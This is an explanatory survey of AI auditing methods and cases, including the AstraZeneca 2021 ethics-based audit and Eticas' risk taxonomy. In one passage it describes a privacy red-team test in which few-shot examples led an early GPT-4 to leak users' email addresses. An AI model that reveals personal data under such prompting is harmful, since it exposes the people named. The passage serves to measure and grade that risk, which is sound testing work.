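*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three audits. Outside auditors would conduct all three, but in active collaboration with the companies that develop the models, because those companies have most of the expertise and resources needed to evaluate them.

A governance audit examines the organisation that develops the model. The auditor reviews how it manages quality and risk, has it document how it built the model and for what purpose, and maps who is responsible for what. This requires the deepest access, including to staff, internal documents and training data. The auditor can establish whether the developer takes sensible precautions, such as licences that forbid dangerous uses, but learns little about whether a particular product will discriminate or mislead. For example, an auditor of Microsoft's management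 would not have come across New York's rules on tips.

A model audit takes place after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a product. The auditor needs access to the model and its training data, and examines at least four properties: performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to attempts to extract training data, and truthfulness. One test of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions from 38 domains. Mökander and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still not be truthful in a specialised domain. City labour law is one such domain. They also doubt that auditors can learn much about unjust discrimination from a model audit, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the jurisdiction.

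An application audit examines one product. The auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is lawful, ethical and within the uses the model's developer allows, then studies the product's effects on people before launch and continuously afterwards. Often the auditor needs only to enter questions and read the answers. New York's reporters did part of this work from a public web page, but with such limited access they could not have identified which part of the system was at fault.

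Each of the three audits is supposed to inform the others. If a model audit found that the model tends to invent local laws, the application auditor would check whether the city had accounted for this, perhaps by making the bot decline any question for which it had no source. Logs of wrong answers would go back to the developer, and the governance auditor would check that someone there reads them and updates the model's documentation.

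The proposal's governance audits cover only the developer, but the New York chatbot's worst problems lay with the city, which launched it with these errors and then kept it running. Mökander and colleagues considered auditing downstream organisations too, but thought it impractical because there are so many. An application audit would catch some of this, since it checks whether the owner tested the product and has a plan to monitor it. However, the proposal makes governance and model audits obligatory and application audits selective. That is understandable given the number of organisations, but a city that relied on the obligatory audits could easily have launched the same bot.

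The proposal also leaves open who should do the audits. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024), a later version, suggests that developers should eventually fund an independent industry body to conduct or commission all three audits. It adds that governance audits make sense while few organisations can train such models, so these audits may become less practical as more organisations learn how.

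Singapore has since tried testing at the application layer. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, ran a pilot that brought together 17 organisations using generative AI and 16 outside testing firms. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just its model. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) describes the cases, which included an airport assistant and a tool that summarises medical reports. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* describes a smaller pilot run by the American standards institute NIST, with seven applications from five organisations.

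The Singapore participants found it hard to decide what to test. They mostly used test data specific to the use, and rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to check for unsafe content in products for the public. This is decent evidence that general tests of a model don't give its users the information they want. It is weaker evidence for ethics-based auditing, because most of the organisations were interested in accuracy, legal compliance and content safety, and AI Verify Foundation excluded process audits from the pilot, so nobody combined the layers. The work continues as a permanent "sandbox", which started in July 2025 according to the OECD.

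### Starting from one use

Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, propose that an auditor should choose a single use and watch people at work before testing anything. They call this a contextual audit. The auditor uses observation, interviews and the system's documentation to answer five questions:

1. What does the system record, and what does it infer from the record?
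2. How does a person or object become readable to the system?
3. How do people establish the correct answer, and how did they do so in the past?
4. What does that "correct" answer take for granted?
5. Whom could those assumptions harm in this particular use?

The researchers studied motion capture, in which cameras track markers on a person's suit and software infers the position of the skeleton. It is used in film and games, but also in workplace safety monitoring. The researchers chose to focus on creative work and joined the staff of a motion-capture stage at New York University in June and July 2023. After a day of training, they ran experiments for two weeks. They also interviewed the staff.

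The researchers learned that the staff trusted the system once they had calibrated it, unless the figure on the screen looked "wonky", with a stretched neck or a twisted limb. This visual check catches gross errors but presumably misses an upper arm that is two centimetres too short. The documentation and an earlier literature review showed that developers had based such systems on data from a small number of bodies, mostly thin and male. The researchers therefore decided to test whether the measurements were reliable across body sizes, between sexes and over time.

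The researchers had no correct answer to test against. The length of a forearm could mean the length of a bone, which nobody can measure directly in a living person, or the distance between two points on the skin. Measuring with a tape also depends on assumptions. They borrowed a principle called symmetry from the sociology of science and treated the tape and the cameras as equally likely to be wrong.

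The researchers measured 24 people with both a tape and cameras, and 12 of them again about a month later. They looked for differences between the methods that depended on the person's body, such as a gap of two centimetres for broad shoulders and four for narrow ones, rather than a tape reading that was always two centimetres greater. They found that the gap in shoulder width grew as shoulders got narrower, and the gap in standing height grew with height. They found no significant difference between the sexes.

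Harvey and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the finding about sex needs particular caution. They counted a measurement as reliable if they found no statistically significant pattern, so a small study is more likely than a large one to pass a system. With 11 men and 13 women, they could easily have missed a real difference. They were also less skilled than the staff at placing markers, so some of the errors may have been their own rather than the system's.

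The staff helped shape this audit by explaining their work to the researchers and checking the placement of markers. The manufacturer provided its documentation. The researchers therefore developed the method with the system's users, who knew how it was used in practice but could not change the software.

Other research suggests that the fieldwork is worthwhile. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of a child welfare tool in which caseworkers reduced the tool's racial bias by following its advice selectively, so an audit of the scores alone would have overstated the harm. They also cite evidence that a language model's benchmark results vary with the user's chat history. But a method that takes weeks for one use cannot cover thousands, so owners will have to reserve it for the uses with the highest stakes. Symmetry is useful in even fewer cases. It helps with contested ideas such as "toxic"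 language, but an auditor of New York's chatbot should not treat the chatbot's answers about tips and the city's law on them as equally likely to be right.

### Faults between the parts

Even a careful audit of every component can miss faults in how the components work together. A chatbot might pick the right page 95% of the time, read it correctly 95% of the time and state the result clearly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three steps go right in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. About one answer in seven is then faulty, although each component would pass a test with a 95% threshold.

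Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed audits that deal with such connections, keeping 58 of the 4,259 documents they screened. They distinguish connections between a system's components, between a system and the place where people use it, and between two or more AI systems. In a hospital, an auditor might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format, how doctors fit its advice into their work, or what happens when a language model's summaries feed a second model that predicts risk.

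The 58 documents reviewed suggest a young and scattered field. Of these, 38 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and only 17 dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. The documents named 33 qualities to assess, but those specific to integration were rare. Six documents assessed whether the parts were compatible, five whether anything was missing, and four whether someone clearly had the authority to make decisions. Some audits claimed to examine a system but measured only its model.

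Audits shared among owners were rarer still. Outside vendors took part in 15 of the 58, usually to supply information, and model providers and integrators seldom worked together to trace a fault through the whole chain. The 2021 AstraZeneca audit met a similar obstacle with systems the company had bought. Davis and colleagues also mention Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Testing the model would not reveal that risk, but an auditor could ask the integrator what happens to its customers if the supplier cuts it off.

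### One audit company's common structure

If every use needs its own audit, auditors will keep redefining the same risks. The auditing company Eticas has published a shared vocabulary based on its work on more than fifty systems, including government chatbots, in twelve sectors. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) divides risks into 10 categories and 70 active subcategories. It splits a risk that needs two test methods and merges two risks that auditors would always test together.

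The company separates the parts of an audit that stay the same from those that change. Definitions and grading rules apply to every audit, while tests and severity limits apply to a whole class of technology, such as language models. The company then adjusts these for the sector and finally adds the details of the individual audit. The owner contributes knowledge mainly at this last stage. In New York, the auditor could have taken the definition of an unreliable answer from the shared material, then added the details about the city's labour law and the waiter.

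The main example concerns leaks of personal data. A tester puts email addresses into a conversation and tries to make the model reveal them. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 revealed none when the tester simply asked, 51% after one example of a model giving such data away, and 84% after three. On a severity scale from 0 to 5, these results score 1, 4 and 5. The worst score decides the grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest. The average leak rate of 45% would have hidden how quickly leaks increased when the tester supplied examples.

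The limits also depend on the kind of leak. Leaks of data that a user typed in reach the top severity at a rate of 60%, but leaks of data that the model memorised in training reach it at 30%, because the user does not know that anyone is exposed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues add that in regulated settings a single leak may be serious whatever the rate, so even a standard scale leaves room for judgement about the case.

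The figures for GPT-4 come from a published benchmark, not from a client's system. The fifty audits shaped the categories, but they don't show that the grades are accurate. Eticas publishes only 32 of the 70 subcategories and keeps nearly all of its severity limits private. Two auditors could therefore put the same fault in the same category and grade it differently, which makes their audits harder to compare even though they share categories.

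Auditors could treat two uses as one context, and audit them together, if both uses need the same tests, have the same standard of correctness and affect the same people. Answering questions about tips and about housing vouchers would then be separate uses of New York's bot, even though they share a web page, because a wrong answer harms workers in one case and tenants in the other.

### Moral dilemmas as a test

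Giving a model moral dilemmas and grading its answers would be an audit of the model, and auditors would learn little from it about any particular use. The test is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it doesn't require an owner's cooperation. It could also meet the 2021 definition of an ethics-based audit, if the tester states which principles the answers should follow and treats the answers as the behaviour being assessed.

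A model might write a thoughtful essay on whether a restaurant owner should share the tips, and then, when a real owner asks a practical question, wrongly say that keeping them is legal. The harm comes from the false statement about the law. A good score on general truthfulness questions doesn't guarantee true answers in a specialised domain, so a good score on moral dilemmas can hardly guarantee good conduct there. Mökander and colleagues also point out that simple measures of moral concepts tend to bear little resemblance to real situations.

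Dilemmas are more useful when they resemble what the product is used for. In an application audit of an app that advises people on caring for elderly parents, an auditor could legitimately collect typical questions from users, agree with the owner and some carers on what a bad answer would be, and test the whole app on those questions. To justify a general set of dilemmas, someone would have to show that models that score better on it also cause less harm in actual products.

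### Agents

Choosing the context is even harder with AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions, often with other companies' tools. Suppose New York had replaced its chatbot with an agent that files permit applications. The agent might submit the right form but send an employee's personal data to the wrong office along the way. An auditor who checked only the finished application would miss the error. AI Verify Foundation, whose pilot included a fact-checking tool with an agentic workflow, considers it necessary to test agents at intermediate steps. To check those steps, the auditor would need logs from every company whose tools the agent used.

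There is little evidence about how such audits go. The searches by Davis and colleagues ended in November 2024, too early to include the agents of 2025 and 2026. Eticas lists agents among the systems it has assessed and gives them their own risk category, which includes the risk that an agent able to delete files reads too much into an instruction. But its fully worked example is the leak test on a chat model. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also found that the binding rules they compared, including the EU's AI Act, were developed before agents were widely used and correspond only loosely to these risks. An auditor who checks an agent against the Act alone will therefore leave much of its behaviour unexamined, and has to agree with the owners on the remaining questions.

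## The AstraZeneca audit of 2021

The drug company AstraZeneca underwent an ethics-based audit in the last quarter of 2021 while two academic researchers observed. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes how the company prepared, what its staff and the auditors discussed, and what difficulties they faced. The paper does not reproduce the auditors' report, so it contains far more about the process than about the auditors' conclusions.

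The researchers followed the company for 12 months, joining weekly online meetings and reading working documents. In some meetings employees prepared for the audit among themselves, and in others the auditors questioned them and went through their paperwork. The researchers also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once. To put people at ease, they took notes instead of recording, so nobody can check the quotations against audio. They found new interviewees through earlier ones, which is a normal way to study an organisation but tends to miss people who have nothing to do with the project, and those people turned out to matter at AstraZeneca.

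An AstraZeneca studentship, administered by Oxford University, paid for Mökander's doctorate, and the researchers got their access through that relationship. They acknowledge that such ties can push researchers towards findings the partner wants to hear. Their paper includes a fair amount that is unflattering to the company, which is some reassurance against this bias.

In *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) also describe the AstraZeneca case, this time with three of the company's employees as co-authors. They write that as a team they "helped guide and coordinate" the company's new rules for AI, which is more than observing. In the preprint of the same paper, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024) write that the employees shaped and drove the work, while the two academics observed it for two years. The employees' praise for the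 company's guidance should carry somewhat less weight because they belonged to the research division's data office, which had written much of it.

### From principles to an audit

AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees at the time and used AI for many tasks. Its researchers used it to search networks of biomedical facts for possible drugs and to analyse medical images. The company also used AI to sort reports of side effects by severity, so that staff could deal with the worst first.

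In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published five principles, under which the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". Staff had spent over six months drafting them, with internal workshops and advice from outside experts. The company adopted the principles partly because it expected them to strengthen its brand and help it prepare for coming laws.

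AstraZeneca's business areas largely run themselves, and the company let each one set up its own oversight of AI as long as it respected the principles. To support all the areas, central staff then wrote a compliance document and an online "playbook", set up a board to review high-risk uses, and started an internal advice service. Finally, the company commissioned the audit.

The compliance document turns each principle into a few commitments. Under "fair", staff should endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets and to treat people equitably in a system's design, process and outcomes. Under "accountable", they should apply more governance to systems with more impact and risk. These commitments are more specific than the one-word principles, but an auditor still can't test them directly. For example, somebody has to decide whom a dataset of lung scans must include, and in what numbers, before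 an auditor can judge whether it is inclusive.

AstraZeneca made "transparent" easier to check by treating it as a procedural requirement. According to Mökander and colleagues, every business area had to be open about its use of AI and about the strengths and limits of its systems. An auditor can ask to see a statement of these, but will find it harder to judge how good the statement is, since a team may sincerely describe the limits it knows about and miss the worst one.

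The playbook offers practical guidance on developing, testing and deploying AI, and summarises the regulations that apply to different uses. Staff keep updating it, so an auditor would have to note which version a project team had. Otherwise the auditor might fault the team for not following advice that was added later.

AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and an outside professional services firm carried it out. A non-disclosure agreement keeps the firm's name secret. Mökander and Floridi call the firm an independent third party, but AstraZeneca hired it, so it was a second-party auditor by Costanza-Chock and colleagues' definition.

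The auditors reviewed the company's overall structures and processes for governing AI and examined selected projects in depth. They wanted to know whether the processes were sound and complete, and whether the different parts of the organisation followed them. They used the five principles as the baseline, and the results were for the company's own decision-makers. Even the in-depth reviews were process audits. The auditors relied on interviews and sample documents, and did not examine source code, datasets or outputs in detail.

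### Open questions and shared arguments about measurement

The auditors asked open-ended questions rather than recording a yes or no for each item on a list, so that managers and developers had to explain how and why they had built a system. For example, the auditors asked whether the company had rules about when and how it used AI, and what evidence could show that a system was fair or robust. One auditor told the researchers that the rich information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions".

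The researchers thought the most fruitful moments came when the company's experts and the auditors debated how to measure the properties of particular models. These debates made both sides question what they meant by words like "fairness". In doing so, they developed the method together, more or less as the 2021 papers had described.

In an invented example, a program marks side-effect reports as urgent or routine, and the auditor asks what would show that it is robust. The developers might propose feeding it misspelled reports. A drug-safety expert might object that misspellings are a minor problem compared with the launch of a drug whose side effects the program has never seen. The auditor could then ask how long after a launch anyone checks the program. The expert may not know, but this is a much better question than "Is the system robust?", and none of them would have arrived at it alone.

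The researchers also report that the audit had the same objective in all business areas, but the method of verification varied. This is relevant to the dispute over fixed and local methods because it suggests that a company can hold its units to one set of principles without asking them all for the same evidence.

It is less clear how much the debates achieved. Mökander and Floridi do not report which measures the two sides settled on, or whether anybody calculated them. Without technical tests, the auditors could discuss how to measure fairness but could not find out whether a model was fair. The researchers conclude that measures are mainly useful for prompting ethical deliberation and informing design, not for deciding whether a system is "ethical". That is a reasonable view of a meeting between developers and auditors, but it would not help a patient whose urgent report the program had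 marked as routine.

The judgement "most fruitful" comes from two people who had recommended collaborative audits the year before. They name confirmation bias as a risk and tried to manage it by alternating between earlier research and what they observed at the company. No one compared the open questions with a checklist on the same projects, so a well-made checklist might have produced much of the same information in less time.

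At least one participant complained that the discussion covered only basic assumptions and the completeness of documents, adding, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The researchers reply that a process audit is forward-looking, because better processes shape future systems, and that it needs less access to confidential data than a code review. Both points are fair, but the complaint also has merit, because a team can document a bad model very well.

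### Deciding what counts as AI

Auditing a company's AI requires some agreement on which systems are AI, and AstraZeneca's staff disagreed. The internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add new rules to methods that had worked well for years. One manager insisted, "We are not doing any AI projects", and said the team only did large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. Mökander and colleagues recall "countless meetings" about what counted as AI.

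The company eventually stopped trying to define AI precisely. It kept a loose general definition and listed in the playbook the capabilities that bring a system under the principles, such as imitating cognitive tasks, with examples of what is in and out of scope. For example, a t-test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference between two averages, is out of scope when someone runs it as part of data analysis. An automated statistical test is in scope when it informs decisions that affect people, such as by sorting patients into different arms of a clinical trial.

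So the same calculation can be in or out of scope, depending on whether it runs automatically and how people use the result. This is sensible, since being put in the wrong arm of a trial affects a patient the same way whether the error came from a neural network or a century-old formula. It also means that the manager who did only "analytics" might be in scope anyway.

A list of examples can't cover every case, though. A company might, for example, use a program that ranks doctors for sales visits. The program runs automatically, but a sales manager could say that it affects only the salespeople's schedules, while a patient whose doctor never hears about a useful drug might disagree. Someone has to decide whether each new system is in scope, and business areas that govern themselves may decide differently. According to Mökander and colleagues, a company that defines its scope has to trade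 precision, ease of use and generality against one another. AstraZeneca's list seems easy to use but poor on generality.

Staff then rate each system in scope as low, medium or high risk, and systems with higher ratings get more oversight. The rating depends on the kinds of harm the system could do to people or the company, and on how far it makes decisions without human judgement.

Because nobody had firmly defined what counted as an AI system, it was difficult to compile a complete inventory of the company's AI systems, and the auditors did not have one. They depended on the business to identify and select the projects for in-depth review.

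Letting managers choose the systems can make an audit much less likely to include a faulty one. As a rough illustration, suppose one in ten of a large company's AI systems has a serious fault. An auditor who examines ten at random has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one faulty system. If managers choose the ten, and only one in fifty of the systems they put forward has such a fault, the chance falls to about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Managers may do this without meaning to hide anything, since they would naturally choose projects with tidy documents and a team leader who has time to answer questions, and such projects are probably better run than most.

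AstraZeneca's managers chose the projects, and the auditors could not say how typical those projects were, so the findings cannot be generalized to the rest of the company's AI. Mökander and Floridi do not suggest that the managers chose flattering projects, and they don't report how many projects the auditors examined. An auditor in this position could ask each unit to list the automated results that somebody acted on in the past month, and draw projects from those lists at random. This would take the choice away from managers, although the lists would have gaps.

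### Units that understood risk differently

Since oversight depended on risk, the business areas also needed a shared definition of risk, but the audit showed that they had none. The research division built many of its own systems, and a central office managed its data. Many of its employees worked directly with patients or patient data, so they thought first of harm to patients. In the commercial division, salespeople mostly used analytics software as a tool for their work, and staff tended to understand risk in financial or contractual terms. One employee had to keep reminding colleagues with a background in data protection that AI ethics covered more than privacy breaches.

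AstraZeneca could not rule out harm to patients by always choosing the most cautious option. The company trains AI to spot patterns in how patients respond to treatment, including signs that a drug is unsafe. A slow approval process might keep a faulty system away from patients, but it might also delay a good one that would have caught a dangerous drug.

The two papers give slightly different advice on how to audit such a company. Mökander and Floridi would use the same procedures everywhere for compliance assurance (checks against the law), but they would adapt the open-ended risk assurance to each unit's understanding of risk. In the paper with company staff, Mökander and colleagues point out that laws vary so much between countries and sectors that one set of legal checks may not be feasible across a multinational. They think every unit can and should go through the same kind of risk audit,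 because open questions let managers justify different answers.

The second version seems better, partly because the first would let the commercial division avoid thinking about patients. If the auditor adapts the questions to how that division already sees risk, they will be about contracts and money. Local knowledge should affect how a unit answers and what evidence it offers, but the unit should still have to answer questions it would not have thought to ask.

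### Systems the company had bought

To check the commitment to robust, inclusive datasets, the auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their training data. Teams that had trained a model themselves could answer. For systems from outside suppliers, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the data or how the supplier had used it. One participant, who also could not see what the audit had to do with AI, said of a particular system, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." They had tried to get it without success, and told the auditors to ask the external partner.

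Drug companies often work with outside partners. AstraZeneca, for example, worked with the British start-up BenevolentAI on treatments for chronic kidney disease, combining its own expertise and datasets with the start-up's network of biomedical facts. In such a partnership, each company may hold information that someone auditing the other would need.

Mökander and Floridi worry that if a company examines the systems it builds more strictly than those it buys, a manager with a risky project has a reason to give it to a supplier. Floridi calls moving unethical work to places with weaker rules "ethics dumping". The researchers don't report that anyone at AstraZeneca did this. They recommend applying the same requirements to every system and adding ethical criteria to the company's existing procurement process and its contracts with research partners.

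Procurement is the right place to start, because a buyer has the most influence before it signs. A contract could require the supplier to describe its training data, report results for different groups of patients and answer an auditor's questions. Such terms work less well when the supplier is much bigger than the buyer, or when it bought the data from someone else and knows little about it. They also don't help with systems the company already owns.

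The buyer of an AI system can test its outputs even without access to the training data. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads lung scans and cannot learn whose scans the supplier trained it on. The hospital can run the program on scans from its own patients, whose diagnoses it knows, and compare the error rates for men and women or for older and younger people. If the program misses 5% of tumours in men and 15% in women, the hospital has found a problem, though not its cause. The hospital would need enough confirmed cases in each group to make the comparison. This test is a technical audit, which the AstraZeneca auditors did not do. A process audit is weakest for bought systems, because another company developed them.

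### Preparing for the audit

Some of the clearest changes happened before the auditors had found anything. The approaching audit gave managers a reason to discuss the principles with their teams, and gave business areas a reason to set up the oversight they would soon have to demonstrate. Several interviewees were uneasy about this. One felt the need to remind the team that the purpose was to do the right thing, not to prepare for an audit.

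After drafting the principles, AstraZeneca spent another year spreading them through the business, but when the audit took place, people in some parts of the organisation still did not know that the compliance document existed. Mökander and Floridi found that messages about AI governance worked best when they had the support of senior executives and explained how the rules related to employees' daily work. One employee said that working with the governance team had raised new points to consider when developing an AI system.

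The audit also affected internal politics. The sustainability team had led the work of drafting the principles, but the business areas took over responsibility once the company began to apply them. The researchers observe that any such project can enlarge the mandate or budget of the department that runs it, so people sometimes support an audit for reasons other than ethics.

The rush to prepare is weak evidence for joint development. Staff were reacting to a deadline and the prospect of questions from outsiders, and a fixed checklist with the same deadline might have produced the same rush. The checklist might even have made preparation more efficient, since people would have known what to prepare. But they would then have prepared only what was on it, a drawback the uneasy interviewees sensed.

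### What it cost and what it could show

The audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, equivalent to about three and a half people working full-time. Mökander and colleagues attribute those hours to AstraZeneca's own employees. They add that the company also had to pay the auditors, but they do not disclose the fee.

The preparation probably took more work than the audit. About four full-time staff worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. If they did so for the whole of both years, at 1,700 hours a year each, they spent some 13,600 hours, nearly seven times the audit's 2,000. A company that budgets only for the audit will therefore badly underestimate the work involved. AstraZeneca, with a turnover of $26 billion, could easily afford it. For a start-up with ten employees, the audit alone would take more than a year of one person's work.

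The researchers compare these figures with a European Commission estimate that certifying one AI system under the proposed AI Act would cost about €17,000 to €23,000. At an assumed €60 an hour, AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours would cost €120,000, roughly as much as six certifications. The comparison is loose, because the audit covered a whole company's governance while a certificate covers one system. Still, Mökander and Floridi call the audit "relatively light-touch", and it included no technical tests of models, which would have added to the cost.

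They also argue that companies have a financial incentive to pay for audits because early repairs are cheaper. They cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in testing than in design. That is plausible in general, but they give no example of a fault that this audit caught early or of money it saved.

The case shows that a large, decentralised company can complete an ethics-based audit with open questions, and the researchers are unusually honest in listing the obstacles. Most were ordinary management problems, such as getting independent divisions to agree on a standard or getting busy people to read a document. The researchers stress this because earlier work on such audits had come mostly from philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists.

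Mökander and Floridi's study can't show that the audit made any AI system fairer or safer. They chose only to describe the obstacles, not to measure effects on the systems. To show an improvement, someone would have had to count, for example, how many urgent side-effect reports the sorting software missed before the audit and again a year later, and then rule out other reasons for any change.

The researchers consider AstraZeneca "highly representative" of large firms that have adopted AI principles. Yet in the paper written with company staff, Mökander and colleagues also describe the drug industry as well placed to lead, because it has long experience with sensitive data, strict laws and a need for public trust. If they are right, a retailer or an advertising company would probably find such an audit harder. Other big companies are likely to meet the same obstacles, though their audits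 may not go as smoothly.

### What AstraZeneca has published since

AstraZeneca's later publications show that it expanded its AI rules, but they contain little about the audit. The passage on AI in its *Sustainability Report 2021* mentions a standard operating procedure for responsible AI, issued in October 2021, at about the time the audit began. It also mentions that the ratings firm EthicsGrade ranked AstraZeneca seventh among more than 200 companies for AI ethics. It does not mention the audit, which was surely more thorough than EthicsGrade's assessment.

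At a conference in June 2022, AstraZeneca's head of AI governance, Wale Alimi, spoke about two of the problems the auditors had encountered. Gülen (2022) reports in *Ethical AI* that Alimi named an inventory as one of four foundations of the company's approach. This shows that the company wanted an inventory, but not that it had finished one. On whether purchased systems and research partners met the principles, Alimi said, "I wouldn't say we are there yet."

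Alimi also described a new check for high-risk projects, in which the lead scientist or project manager had to certify at deployment that the project met the company's ethical requirements. This makes one person answerable, which is useful when several teams have worked on a system and each assumes that another checked it. But the person who signs is also the one who most wants to launch, so someone else needs to check the certificates occasionally.

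According to AstraZeneca's *Sustainability Report 2023* (2024), by 2023 the company had a global standard on the ethical use of AI and internal committees for data and AI governance. Its current standards are supposed to cover AI that it buys or uses as well as AI that it develops, according to the OECD's profile of Oliver Patel, who leads AI governance across the company.

The company has kept its decentralised approach. In CDO Magazine's *Should AI Governance Stand on Its Own?* (2025), the chief data officer, Brian Dummann, said that business leaders, rather than a central group, choose their AI projects. The central data office is responsible for AI governance and has added a process for AI risk. Dummann acknowledged that the company was "still evolving" how it managed risk and approvals. In another part of the interview, CDO Magazine reports that the company was merging its separate privacy,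 security and AI reviews so that one assessment could cover several areas, after which staff would decide where to look more closely.

This fits the advice in both 2022 papers to build on existing procedures and avoid duplicating them. It also relies heavily on the first form, because if a team describes its project too narrowly, as the manager who did only "analytics" might have done, nobody may realise that it needs a closer look. Dummann's team also wanted to cut review times from weeks or months to hours or days. A few hours would leave auditors and developers little time to argue about what "robust" means, so the systems that matter most would need a slower review as well.

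In the risk section of its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), AstraZeneca warns investors that AI can amplify discrimination, malfunction, produce results that are hard to explain and directly harm people. It adds that these risks may grow as it uses AI more in sensitive areas such as clinical trials and medical decisions, and that its staff or suppliers may break AI laws despite its precautions. Listed companies routinely publish such warnings, so this one does not mean that anything has gone wrong. But most of the harms AstraZeneca lists would appear in a system's outputs, which the 2021 auditors did not test.

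## What auditors report and whether audits change systems

The AstraZeneca study followed a single audit. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people who coordinate or conduct reviews of how organisations handle the ethics of AI. The interviewees worked at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and the other five audited their own AI.

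The interviews took place from April to August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers looked for auditors on LinkedIn, on company websites and among their own contacts, and 34 of the 100 people they approached took part. All of them worked in the private sector, and nearly all their audits were for private companies. Fifteen of the 23 organisations were in the United States or Spain. The study describes a young industry as its members saw it and leaves out the clients, regulators and journalists who might have seen it differently. People who sell audits have a reason to make them sound good, so their less flattering answers are probably the most reliable.

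### How auditors and clients worked in 2022

Most auditors developed their methods with the client, at least loosely. They worked out the scope together and often kept negotiating it during the audit. An audit could last a few weeks or more than a year, depending on whether the client's staff and data were available. External auditors often hoped the audit would lead to further work, since many also sold consulting. This gave them a commercial reason to be agreeable.

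The auditors also adapted their activities to each client, even if they started with a standard framework. Schiff and colleagues found that the audits broadly followed the stages Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020, from scoping to reflection, but the documents auditors produced at each stage varied. One exception was an internal auditor in Spain, who said every product had to go through a list of 14 "very specific questions" about the company's five principles before launch.

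Auditors often used local methods because they had no common one. Of 161 remarks about difficulties in the work, 42 concerned unclear or missing regulation. Clients asked how to interpret rules that regulators had not settled, and auditors said there were no standard tests even for common problems such as bias. An internal auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it, and declare each system fair or unfair, but "abandoned this idea" after some reading. So the popularity of tailored audits in 2022 is weak evidence that auditors thought they were better.

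Clients usually made the final decision on thresholds. Several auditors built alternative models that were more accurate or less biased, but whoever had requested the audit chose which model and threshold to use.

The auditors mostly talked to data scientists, engineers and technology managers, and in some industries to lawyers and risk managers. They seldom consulted the public or vulnerable groups.

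Even with tailored methods, the audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and auditors spent more effort on identifying risks than on measuring or reducing them. This counts against the argument that open questions help auditors find what a checklist misses. The range of questions was probably narrow because clients wanted to know what regulators would soon ask. Of 324 remarks about why companies wanted an audit, 104 concerned regulation and 69 concerned reputation. System owners who help shape the method can use that influence to keep the audit to familiar topics.

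Almost every audit ended with a technical report, but these reports were almost always for the client's own use. Public reports were mostly hypothetical. One external auditor suggested that a client could edit the internal report for its website, as a "sweetener for regulators".

Many clients were not ready for an audit. They had no list of their models, could not find the data behind them, or no longer knew who had decided on a trade-off. An auditor in the United Kingdom said, "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits." Auditors spent much of their time persuading companies to set up basic records. This work is useful, but the need for it weakens the case for joint methods in such companies, because those methods rely on the owner's knowledge of its own system.

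### What counts as success

When Schiff and colleagues asked how the auditors measured success, many had no specific measure, and some found the question intriguing because they had never thought about it. Others mentioned finishing the report, improving the model's accuracy, reducing differences between groups, or raising the client's revenue. An auditor in Spain said that success starts when the client carries out the recommendations.

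These measures can give very different results. One American auditor enjoyed telling a client that removing 20 features and adjusting some settings had left a model with "far less disparate impact". That may have been a real improvement, but a lower disparity can also mean that the model has become less accurate. The invented hiring filter selected 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. Suppose an adjustment changes these rates to 50% and 30% in both groups. The filter now selects 200 of the 500 people in group A and 170 of the 500 in group B, so the ratio rises from 0.53 to 0.85 and passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor who reported only the ratio would count this as a success, even though the number of qualified people who get an interview falls from 280 to 175.

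Counting completed recommendations avoids that mistake, and public auditors have experience with such counts. The New York City Comptroller's fiscal year 2025 *Report to the Mayor and City Council on City Comptroller Audit Operations*, which is not specifically about AI, describes a change from "once and done" audits to tracking every recommendation until its final status is known. The office publishes the results in an online tracker. An AI auditor could easily do the same if the client agreed to publication.

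The completion rate can also mislead. If an auditor asks for nine new documents and one change to a cut-off score, a company that writes the documents but leaves the score unchanged has completed 90% of the recommendations, but applicants get the same decisions as before. The auditor should report separately which recommendations would change decisions about people.

In 2023, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how New York City's agencies governed their own use of AI, including in policing and child protection. This audit is separate from the comptroller's review of the hiring law. According to Smart Cities Dive, the comptroller rated all three of the audit's recommendations "partially implemented" in a follow-up report of 27 August 2026. The city had still not finished setting requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

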